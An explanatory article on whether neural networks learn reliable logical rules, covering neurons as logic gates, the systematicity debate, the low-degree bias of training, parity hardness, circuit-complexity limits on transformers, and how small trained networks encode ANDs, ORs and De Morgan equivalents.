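# Do neural networks learn reliable logical rules without being trained to follow them?

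## What it means for a network to have learned a rule

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, chooses the settings for these steps. It starts with random settings, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a large set of examples, and adjusts the settings to reduce the errors. The trained network may label scans, flag malicious files or continue a sentence, but its designers usually cannot say how it does so.

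A logical rule is a statement of the form "if this condition holds, then that output follows", where the condition can combine several parts using AND, OR and NOT. Ordinary software consists largely of such rules. A trained network contains no written rules, but parts of it sometimes compute exactly what a rule would. An emergent rule is one that the network computes even though neither its design nor its training objective stated it. Evidence that a network contains such a rule does not establish that the network will follow it reliably.

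### Logic from arithmetic

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, describes ReLU (rectified linear unit) as perhaps the most common choice of function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

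If 1 means true and 0 means false, a neuron with two inputs, both weights 1 and bias −1 computes AND, because ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A negative weight gives NOT, since ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. OR takes slightly more work, because ReLU(x1 + x2) is 2 when both inputs are true. One solution is to compute whether neither input is true, then subtract that value from 1.

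| x1 | x2 | AND: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Neither: ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | OR: 1 − neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron can compute XOR, "one or the other but not both". Suppose a neuron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b could compute it, outputting 1 only when its weighted sum is above zero. The sum for (0, 0) must be at or below zero, so b ≤ 0. The sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be above zero, so w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and since b ≤ 0, w1 + w2 + b > 0 too. But w1 + w2 + b is the sum for (1, 1), which must be at or below zero.

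A hidden layer, a row of neurons between input and output, solves the problem. In the solution Jurafsky and Martin work through, two hidden neurons compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output neuron computes ReLU(h1 − 2·h2).

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | XOR: ReLU(h1 − 2·h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

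The neuron h2 is the AND gate from before. Its job here is to cancel the output when both inputs are true.

The values in trained networks are rarely exactly 0 or 1. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on examples of logical formulas and found what they call soft Boolean logic. AND becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − b), with real numbers as inputs and a threshold b set during training. A soft gate works as AND only while its inputs stay within bounds. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) returns 1 for the inputs 2 and 0, the same output it gives when both inputs are true (1 and 1).

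The link between neurons and logic goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). Its idealised neurons either fire or do not, need a fixed number of excited inputs to fire, and stay silent if any inhibitory input is active. Under those assumptions, a neuron's firing amounts to a proposition about the neurons that feed it. McCulloch and Pitts proved that, in nets without loops, each neuron can be described by a formula built from OR, AND and AND NOT, with time delays, and that each such formula can be realised by some net. They applied this to a known illusion, in which a cold object held briefly to the skin feels warm. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. These nets could not compute NOT on its own, because a neuron with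 no active input could not fire. Modern neurons can compute it because they have a bias, such as the 1 in ReLU(1 − x), which lets them fire without active input.

McCulloch and Pitts designed these nets by hand. They assumed fixed connections and dealt with learning by substituting an equivalent net that does not change. Their theorems therefore establish what networks can express, but not what training will produce. They also observed that indefinitely many different nets realise any one formula, and so "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique".

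### From single neurons to language models

Modern networks stack neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous one's activations as its input. Large language models use a layered design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores the current position against itself and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in a weighted sum of what those positions hold. Each block also contains a feedforward layer, which works on one position at a time and in its basic form is a hidden layer of ReLU neurons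 like those above. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict "are" well in the textbook's sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model has to make the verb depend on "keys" and ignore the nearer noun "cabinet". The training objective contains no rule of grammar, but following one would reduce the model's prediction error.

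Researchers find out what a component contributes by interfering with it. *Ablation* switches a component off or replaces its output with an uninformative value, such as its average. In the XOR network, setting h2 to 0 for every input changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three rows of the table unchanged, so h2 matters only when both inputs are true. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. For example, h2 equals 1 on the input (1, 1), and copying that value into a run on (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changed only h2 and the output changed with it. But the patched network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, a combination that no pair of true-or-false inputs produces. An intervention can therefore show how a network behaves in a state it would never enter by itself. When such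 experiments isolate a set of components and connections that together carry out one task, researchers call that set a circuit.

### Trained on answers, without the rule

"Never trained to follow the rule" covers two different situations. In controlled experiments, a researcher picks a formula such as (A AND B) OR C, uses it to label examples, and trains a network on only the inputs and labels. The researcher knows the correct rule, but it isn't part of the network's design or objective. With natural text, photographs or patient records, there may be no such formula behind the data, and any rule that turns up tells us about the network. Language models belong in this second group. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out that neither the transformer design nor next-word prediction provides any specialised signal for logic. But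 the training text contains logic textbooks and many worked inferences, so the model has had to predict statements of logical rules, though nothing required it to apply them.

A network may also follow a rule because someone built it in. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) distinguishes several ways to do this. A designer can set the weights so that the network provably implements the rule, but there is no mathematical guarantee that the rule will survive later training on data. A designer can also write the rule into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that every violation increases the loss. This doesn't guarantee the intended result either, because the network may satisfy the rule through a simple interpretation nobody intended. The architecture itself can also impose a rule, which should then not count as emergent. For example,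 most classifiers end in a step that selects the single highest-scoring category, which enforces "exactly one of these labels" whatever the weights are.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense go on to argue that ordinary training is itself a way of encoding logic in the loss, since one can describe a dataset in logical terms. If so, the contrast is one of degree. It still matters here, because a finite set of labelled examples fixes the right answer only for those examples, and what the network does with the rest is the thing in dispute.

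Many language models are now a borderline case. After learning to predict text, they are trained on problems in mathematics, logic or programming, and a program checks their final answers and rewards correct ones. The reward is not based on any rule of inference, but it favours computations that reach the same answers as valid inference, and does so far more directly than next-word prediction. A rule found in such a model may have emerged, but the training strongly favoured it, so it is weak evidence about what prediction alone produces.

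### Three claims of increasing strength

People who report that a network "has learned" a rule may be making any of three claims:

- On test data, the network's outputs match the rule.
- A variable inside the network stands for the rule's condition, and changing that variable changes the output as the rule would require.
- The network follows the rule on every input in a stated range, including inputs unlike its training data. Only in this case is the rule *reliable*.

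Matching the rule on test data is the easiest to show, but it can mislead. Loo and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, written descriptions of objects ("medium blue rectangle") with labels saying which ones fitted an invented adjective such as "wudsy". After each set, the model had to state the rule and label new objects. Over 34 rules built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR, it labelled 93.4% of the last quarter of objects correctly, about the same as human participants. Yet its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. When the true rule was "circle and blue", for example, the model settled on "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had been shown. The model's labels agreed with its own stated rules 96.3% of the time, so the gap arose because wrong rules gave mostly correct labels, not because the model described its rules poorly.

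A network can get a perfect test score without having learned the intended rule, as an invented hospital alarm shows. The alarm should sound on "fever AND stiff neck AND NOT recent vaccination". If the three conditions are coded as f, s and v, each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute this rule: ReLU(f + s − v − 1) gives 1 for the right combination and 0 for the other seven. But if the training records come from a winter in which no recently vaccinated patient had both symptoms, the simpler neuron ReLU(f + s − 1), which leaves out vaccination, is also right about every training record and every test record from that winter, however many there are. Patching would even confirm that an internal variable for "fever AND stiff neck" causes the alarm. If a vaccination campaign begins in spring and the vaccine gives some patients both symptoms, the alarm will wrongly sound for all of them.

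Even if training had found the correct neuron, its reliability would depend on the range of inputs. It is right on all eight yes-or-no combinations, which can be checked by hand. But suppose the hospital records fever as a graded number, with 2 for a very high temperature. A patient with that fever, no stiff neck and no vaccination gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 0 − 1) = 1, so the alarm goes off when it shouldn't. Graded inputs also have too many possible values to check one by one. Showing that a network is reliable over a whole range requires a mathematical proof, which researchers have produced for some networks. Without a proof, the claim of reliability rests on a sample of inputs.

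### The systematicity argument

The worry that a network might handle one case and miss a logically parallel one has a longer history in the philosophy of mind. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked the proposal that networks of simple units could serve as models of thought. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. On their view, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q".

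A machine that works on structured symbols has this property by construction. The expression "P&Q" contains "P" as a part, and a single operation can extract that part from every expression of this form, however long P and Q are. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a unit labelled "P&Q" has no parts. The label is only for human readers and doesn't affect how the network runs. Each inference needs its own connection, so a network can make one inference without being able to make the other.

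They did not deny that someone could build a systematic network, but they held that it would merely implement a symbol system in different hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols offers no alternative to them. Network models meant to meet the challenge appeared within a few years of its original statement, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

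This argument holds up well as a claim about what a network's design guarantees, and the hospital alarm has exactly the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The argument does not show that a trained network *will* have such gaps, because that depends on what training selects. Their premise about people is also less secure than they made it sound. Loo and colleagues cite many experiments in which people reason differently about formally equivalent problems depending on how the experimenter presents them. Loo and colleagues also suggest a possibility that the dilemma leaves out, which is that a network might acquire its own operators that perform part of the function of AND, OR and NOT, perform all of it over a limited domain, or give results that vary with the subject matter. Such an operator could pass every test drawn from its own domain and still be unreliable outside it.

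## What theory says about which rule training selects

The hospital alarm went wrong because two different rules fitted the same records. More than one rule usually fits a set of examples. For instance, seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a rule can output yes or no for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If 64 of the combinations are labelled, 2⁶⁴ rules, about 2 × 10¹⁹, agree with every label. For any unlabelled combination, half of these rules output yes and half output no, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than a coin toss. Trained networks often do much better, so something besides the examples favours some rules over others.

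### A frozen input

Theorists usually write the inputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. If −1 stands for "true", the product x1·x2 is XOR, because it equals −1 when exactly one input is −1. Suppose x1·x2 is the target, but x2 is +1 in every training example.

| x1 | x2 | Target x1·x2 | Rule "x1" | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
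| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

The simpler rule "x1" fits every training example but is wrong on every input with x2 = −1. If the target had been "x1", the training data would have been identical, so no learning method can be right in both cases.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule networks learn when a whole region of inputs is missing like this. Their answer depends on the degree of a function. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct inputs, each with a coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3). The degree is the number of inputs in the longest product with a nonzero coefficient, so majority has degree 3, x1·x2 has degree 2 and x1 has degree 1.

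Abbe and colleagues found that gradient training tends toward the lowest-degree function that fits the data. They rank functions of equal degree by the sum of the squared coefficients on the longest products, with smaller sums ranking lower, and break ties by comparing the next longest products, and so on. Exactly one function that fits the data ranks lowest.

The hospital alarm shows how specific this prediction is. With −1 for yes, the intended rule, "fever AND stiff neck AND NOT recent vaccination", is (1 − f)(1 − s)(1 + v)/8, which is 1 when the alarm should sound and 0 otherwise. It has degree 3. The winter's records lacked only vaccinated patients with both symptoms, so every function that fits them has the form

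(1 − f)(1 − s)(1 + v)/8 + c·(1 − f)(1 − s)(1 − v)/8,

where c is the output for those missing patients. The coefficient on f·s·v is (1 − c)/8, which vanishes only if c = 1. So the lowest-degree fit is exactly "fever AND stiff neck".

The tie-break also matters for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but don't determine it. Suppose the target is x1, and the shortcut x2 equals x1 throughout training. Every rule a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 then fits the training data. The sum a² + (1 − a)² is smallest at a = ½, so the lowest function gives x1 and x2 equal weight and outputs zero when they disagree.

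### Where the low-degree preference holds

The proofs cover much simpler networks than the ones in use.

| Network | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features: hidden weights stay random, only output weights change | Proof | Lowest-degree fit, in the limit of many neurons and many inputs |
| Diagonal linear network (each input has its own chain of weights), two or more layers | Proof | Nearly ignores a frozen input, if initial weights are small |
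| Fully connected linear network, two layers | Proof | The same, under a further condition on the initial weights |
| Transformer in which every position can read every other | Experiment | Very close to the lowest-degree fit |
| Transformer in which positions read only themselves and earlier ones | Experiment | Usually low-degree, with exceptions |
| Ordinary layered network with four hidden layers | Experiment | A mixture of the lowest-degree fit and the target |

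Of the three proofs, only the one for random features applies to the XOR example, because the other two concern linear networks, which cannot compute x1·x2. It assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs while the total number, d, grows, and that training covers every combination of input values outside the missing region. A random neuron responds mainly to single inputs and only weakly to products, with the squared coefficient on a product of k inputs shrinking like 1/dᵏ. A high-degree function therefore needs large output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it favors low-degree functions. The proof also requires a condition on the activation function that ReLU does not meet, though a weaker form of this preference holds with ReLU.

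The evidence for transformers is only experimental. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on 15 variables, each +1 or −1, to compute the XOR of two of them, which is their product. They withheld every example in which both were −1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the other three pairs is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 on the withheld pair, where the correct answer is +1. Over ten runs, the transformer learned almost exactly this polynomial.

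The rule a transformer learns can depend on inputs that do not affect the target. When the target was a product of four inputs, one of them held constant, and there were no other inputs, the transformer nearly recovered the full product. Adding a few irrelevant inputs made it learn the lower-degree rule again.

Results are less regular for transformers that, like language models, read only the current and earlier positions. For the target x1·x2 with x2 frozen at +1, every function of these two inputs that fits has the form (1 − α)·x1 + α·x1·x2, where α measures how much of the true product the network has learned. On inputs with x2 = −1 this equals (1 − 2α)·x1, so the sign is right only if α is above ½. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on eight versions of the task, which differed in where the two relevant inputs stood among 16 and which of the two was frozen. Without position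 embeddings (vectors that encode where each token stands), α was 0.55 in one version, 0.47 in another, and between −0.02 and 0.15 in the rest. With position embeddings, the largest value was 0.17 and the other seven were within 0.02 of zero. Even the best case, 0.55, gives an output of −0.1·x1 where the right answer is −x1. These networks were small and trained on fixed-length inputs, so the results are only suggestive about models trained to predict text.

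### A built-in preference for simple functions

Other researchers study which functions a network computes when its weights are random, before any training. One can write the outputs of a function of seven yes-or-no inputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and measure the function's complexity by how much the string compresses. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that ReLU networks with random weights produce highly compressible functions far more often than others.

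In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this preference explains good performance by varying its strength. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens such a network's preference for simple functions. They trained the networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger preference made markedly fewer errors when the target function was simple, but all the networks did poorly when it was very complex. Over 1,000 random starts, the strong-preference network most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while the weak-preference network typically settled on a more complex one.

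Mingard and colleagues estimated that even in the weak-preference network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity, and there were enough complex ones to outweigh that advantage. In the strong-preference network, the preference for simple functions and the greater number of complex ones roughly cancelled out.

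Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally badly on inputs it has not seen, so a preference for simplicity helps only because the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple. It also matters how the training data are sampled. The inputs that Mingard and colleagues left out of training were scattered among those they included, and with that kind of sampling a simple but wrong rule usually contradicts some training example. When x2 is held constant, however, no training example contradicts the rule "x1". A learner that always picks the simplest fit gets the intended rule only when the training data contradict every simpler rule.

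The measure of simplicity also matters. The rule "the answer is −1 if an odd number of inputs are −1" is short for any number of inputs, but its degree is as high as possible. With three inputs and training examples in which at most one is −1, the lowest-degree fit is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2. When two inputs are −1, it gives −3 instead of the correct +1. Abbe and colleagues use such cases to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. They suggest that for reasoning tasks, preferring symmetry or short descriptions would often be better than preferring low degree.

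### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is XOR over many inputs. In ±1 notation it is the product of the inputs in some set S, and changing any one of them reverses the answer. A network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU neurons can compute it, where |S| is the number of inputs in S. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can also find S easily, using a number of examples proportional only to d, the total number of inputs.

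Gradient descent has a harder time because it improves a network in small steps. In a majority vote of three random inputs, each input alone agrees with the answer 75% of the time, so giving it some weight reduces the error at once. In parity, if the inputs are uniformly random, any rule that leaves out even one input in S agrees with the answer exactly half the time, so learning only part of the rule barely reduces the error.

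In 1998 Michael Kearns proved that any algorithm that learns from approximate statistical averages needs exponentially many of them for some parity. This left open whether one particular parity, such as the product of all the inputs, might be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that every sufficiently large parity is hard for one standard set-up: a single hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, Gaussian random initial weights, uniformly random inputs, and gradient descent with Gaussian noise of size σ added at each step. They score the network by the average product of its output and the right answer, which is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for a useless one. After T steps of size η, the score is within exp(−|S|/18) of zero, with probability at least

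1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·exp(−|S|/18).

A neuron's gradient averages the parity's alternating signs over the inputs that activate the neuron. For most weights, these signs almost cancel, leaving a gradient so much smaller than the added noise that the weights change at random.

The theorem explains why parity is hard, but it doesn't predict how large a parity must be before training fails. It requires d ≥ 30 and |S| ≥ 72·max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))}. With 1,000 neurons, 2,000 inputs, σ = 0.01 and a million steps, the parity must cover at least about 1,500 inputs. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities. Abbe and colleagues found that an ordinary layered network could not learn a parity of 30 inputs even from 100,000 examples.

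The same 30-input parity became learnable when Abbe and colleagues changed the order of the examples, beginning with inputs that contained at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. Skewed inputs can help for a similar reason. If each input is +1 three-quarters of the time, its average is ½. For the parity x1·x2·x3, the average product of x1 and the answer is then the average of x2·x3, or ¼, while the average product of an irrelevant input x4 and the answer is 1/16. Both averages are zero under uniform inputs, so the skew makes relevant inputs distinguishable from irrelevant ones. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) similarly proves that, for a distribution that partly exposes the relevant inputs, the first gradient step gives those inputs large weights in some neurons.

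*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches can also learn parities from carefully designed initial weights that do not depend on the target parity. Shoshani and Shamir regard such constructions as contrived, since the network in effect simulates a general-purpose computer running Gaussian elimination. The exceptions that depend on the inputs matter more in practice, because real data are seldom uniformly random.

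### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A network cannot learn some rules, however it is trained. It needs only a few neurons to compute one fixed formula, such as (A AND B) OR C. It is much harder to take *any* formula as input and work out whether it is true, for example ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)). *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) defines this task recursively: 0 and 1 are formulas, and applying NOT to a formula, or AND or OR to two formulas, makes another, with no limit on nesting.

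A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so theorists compare it with circuits of fixed depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if each gate may take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numbers have about log n bits of precision. With a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot compute majority votes of unlimited size.

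Evaluating formulas belongs to another class, NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows like log n. It is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a fixed-depth circuit for it would yield one for every problem in the class. A fixed-depth transformer that evaluated every formula correctly would thus imply TC⁰ = NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) states that, unless TC⁰ = NC¹, transformers that encode position by rotating vectors, a common design, cannot solve the problem with a fixed number of layers, a width at most proportional to n, and a precision polynomial in n.

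Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) describe it as open whether TC⁰ even differs from PTIME, the seemingly much larger class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Progress on such questions has been slow. Chen, Tal and Wang note in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026) that for some circuits just two layers deep, no earlier result showed that any problem needs as many as n² gates. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require showing that, at every fixed depth, some problem in NC¹ needs more gates than any fixed power of n. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. That result does not imply the corresponding separation for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog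 Computational Complexity.

Even if the conjecture is true, the limit concerns formulas of unbounded length, and a network could still be right on most of them. In the construction in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025), the number of layers grows with the depth of nesting, which is only about log n for a balanced formula with n parts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that for two related problems, the input length a transformer can handle grows exponentially with its number of layers. A deep model may therefore handle every formula it is likely to be given. Other logical tasks look harder. If NC ≠ P, another standard conjecture, then even a depth that grows logarithmically is not enough to decide whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is consistent. SimpleLogic, a set of puzzles for testing reasoning in networks, uses rules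 of this form.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more computation, because each new token goes back in as input and starts another pass. A model could turn ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) into (0 OR 1), and then into 1, by simplifying only the innermost parts at each step. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that about log n written steps do not take a transformer beyond TC⁰, while a polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems in PTIME, which include evaluating formulas. The proof of the PTIME equivalence assumes that the model splits its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

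He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that if a transformer of fixed depth and log n precision has its written steps replaced by something that does not depend on their content, its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best fixed-depth circuit, however it was trained. In their main test case, the model must find the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. The rearrangements are drawn from a set of 60, so a guess is right one time in 60. They treat it as known that fixed-depth circuits can do no better than guess. At this precision, though, that claim must rest on an unproved assumption, because the task is solvable in polynomial time and a fixed-depth circuit could therefore solve it if TC⁰ equalled PTIME.

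The experiments of He and colleagues agree with the prediction. Small transformers trained to write down the running result after each rearrangement reached perfect accuracy on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements, and their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those written results. Transformers trained without writing down running results were accurate only on short sequences. Adding layers let them handle longer sequences, but their accuracy still collapsed once the sequences were long enough.

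## Small networks trained on examples of a known rule

When the rule is known and the network has only a few dozen neurons, researchers can compare the rule with the individual weights learned in training.

### How trained networks store an AND

Adler and colleagues found that networks trained on examples of a rule such as (x3 AND x6) OR (x2 AND x4) compute it with a method they call feature channel coding. Each AND has a code, which is a set of hidden neurons on which all of its inputs have positive weights. Every neuron in the code computes a soft AND of those inputs, and the output neuron adds the results. Codes may overlap, so one neuron can help compute several ANDs. A simpler and more obvious design would give each AND its own hidden neuron and have the output neuron compute the OR.

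The matrix below is an invented example with five hidden neurons, each with bias −1. The code for (x3 AND x6) is neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the code for (x2 AND x4) is neurons 3, 4 and 5.

| Neuron | Weight on x3 | Weight on x6 | Weight on x2 | Weight on x4 | Output if only x3 and x6 are true | Output if only x3 and x2 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
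| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 3 | 1 |

The columns for x3 and x6 are identical, so both inputs feed the same three neurons. Neuron 3 outputs 1 both when a pair is complete and when x3 and x2 are true, so it can't distinguish these cases on its own. But the three neurons' outputs total 3 in the first case and only 1 in the second, and an output neuron that fires when the total exceeds 2 is correct for all 16 combinations of the four inputs.

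Overlap becomes a problem when many inputs are true at once. Suppose two more pairs of inputs have codes that include neuron 3, bringing the total to four. If one input from each of the four pairs is true, no pair has both inputs true, but neuron 3 alone outputs 4 − 1 = 3, and the network wrongly answers "true".

To find out whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues sorted 16 variables into eight random pairs and used formulas of the form (x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR …, with one AND per pair. They trained networks with 16 hidden neurons on 30,000 labelled examples, each with two to six true variables. In the network they examine most closely, every hidden neuron with a positive output weight, which pushes the answer towards "true", had nearly the same weight for the two members of each pair and a clearly negative bias, as a soft AND requires. The code for (x3 AND x11)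 contained six neurons, one of which also belonged to the codes of three other pairs. In a summary for the software company Red Hat, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit point out that x3 and x11 together activate six code neurons, while x3 and x4, which belong to different pairs, activate only two.

The neurons with negative output weights correct the remaining errors. They tend to have weights of opposite sign for the two members of a pair, so the members cancel when both are true. When only one is true, it can activate the neuron and push the answer towards "false". When x3 and x4 are true, one such neuron outweighs the two misleading code neurons.

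This network had enough neurons to give each pair its own, with eight left over. Adler and colleagues suspect that training produced overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes with a separate neuron for each pair, but they have not proved this.

They could also work out the formula from the weights, without running the network. For each input, they looked for the other input whose first-layer weights, ignoring signs, correlated most strongly with its own. When the training set was large enough to give a low test error, this almost always recovered the whole formula. The method requires knowing in advance that the formula consists of pairs.

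In another experiment, Adler and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a string of 128 zeros and ones contained four ones in a row. The training labels were only yes or no, but the exact positions of all such runs, or their absence, could be read from codes taken from the weights in 82.6% of test strings. When used only to answer yes or no, the codes had error rates of about 7%, compared with 1 to 2% for the full network, so they account for most but not all of the computation.

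### NOT, OR and De Morgan's laws

The code neurons represent negation in the same scheme, using negative weights for negated variables. Adler and colleagues trained a network on (x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28) OR (NOT x10 AND x19 AND x22 AND x23). When x8, x17, x20 and the irrelevant x1 were true, the network output 0.9999, where 1 means true. When x28 was true instead of x1, it output 0.0015, because x28 suppressed the code neurons and activated neurons with negative output weights.

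The main difference between a soft OR and a soft AND is that a soft OR needs no threshold. In networks trained on the OR of all 16 inputs, the neurons that push towards "true" had an average bias close to zero (0.008), compared with −0.61 in networks trained on ANDs of pairs.

The surprise came when Adler and colleagues swapped the operators and trained networks on an AND of eight ORs, (x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12) AND …. They expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs and the output neuron to compute the AND. Instead, most hidden neurons had a negative output weight and computed something like ReLU(b − x3 − x11), which is active only when x3 and x11 are both false. The network had learned

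NOT ((NOT x3 AND NOT x11) OR (NOT x9 AND NOT x12) OR …).

By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A OR B) is the same as NOT A AND NOT B, and NOT (A AND B) is the same as NOT A OR NOT B. Applying them here turns the learned formula into the original one, so the two agree on every input. Because equivalent formulas produce the same labels, labels alone cannot determine which one a network learns. Anyone who searched this network only for the formula as originally written would have missed the rule.

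### How many rules fit in a layer

Adler and colleagues tested whether codes could be a coincidence, using formulas with 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four of 32 inputs. They counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights on all four inputs of a clause. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 such neurons. Chance alone would give about two, because about half the neurons had positive output weights and four random signs are all positive one time in 16.

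With more clauses, the excess over chance was much smaller. For 64 clauses and 128 neurons, the pattern was only about 1.7 times as common as in random weights. This is still a real regularity, but chance would account for most instances of the pattern at that size.

Each clause's code has fewer neurons as the number of clauses grows, because the layer has a limited number of positive weights. A neuron with positive weights on every input would respond equally to four true inputs from one clause and four from different clauses, so only about half of its weights can be positive. In a layer of n neurons and d inputs, half the neurons push the output towards "true", and together they have about n·d/4 positive weights for codes. Coding a clause takes four of these weights per neuron, so k clauses get about n·d/(16k) code neurons each. With 32 inputs, that is 2n/k.

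Trained networks came close to this limit when there were many clauses, and they began to make errors once the average fell below roughly 1.5 to 2 code neurons per clause. According to the formula, the average falls that low when there are about as many clauses as neurons. Errors appeared at that point for all three network sizes tested (16, 32 and 64 neurons). Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had another method to use instead.

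Networks with several outputs, each trained on its own eight-clause formula, had the same limit. With 32 hidden neurons and two outputs (16 clauses), both outputs were right on 97.3% of test inputs. With three outputs (24 clauses), all three were right on 95.1%. With four outputs (32 clauses, as many as there were neurons), error rates rose to about a third, although Adler and colleagues describe these runs as initial attempts.

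### Logical cells

The labels in those experiments came from a logical formula. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, instead looked for logic in a network whose task did not explicitly involve any. They based the task on a model of neurons in the monkey brain that are active when the animal points with its eye, its hand or both. The network received the activity of 55 simulated neurons and had to work out the direction of the movement and whether the eye, the hand or both made it. It had one hidden layer of 50 cells, each with an activation between −1 and 1.

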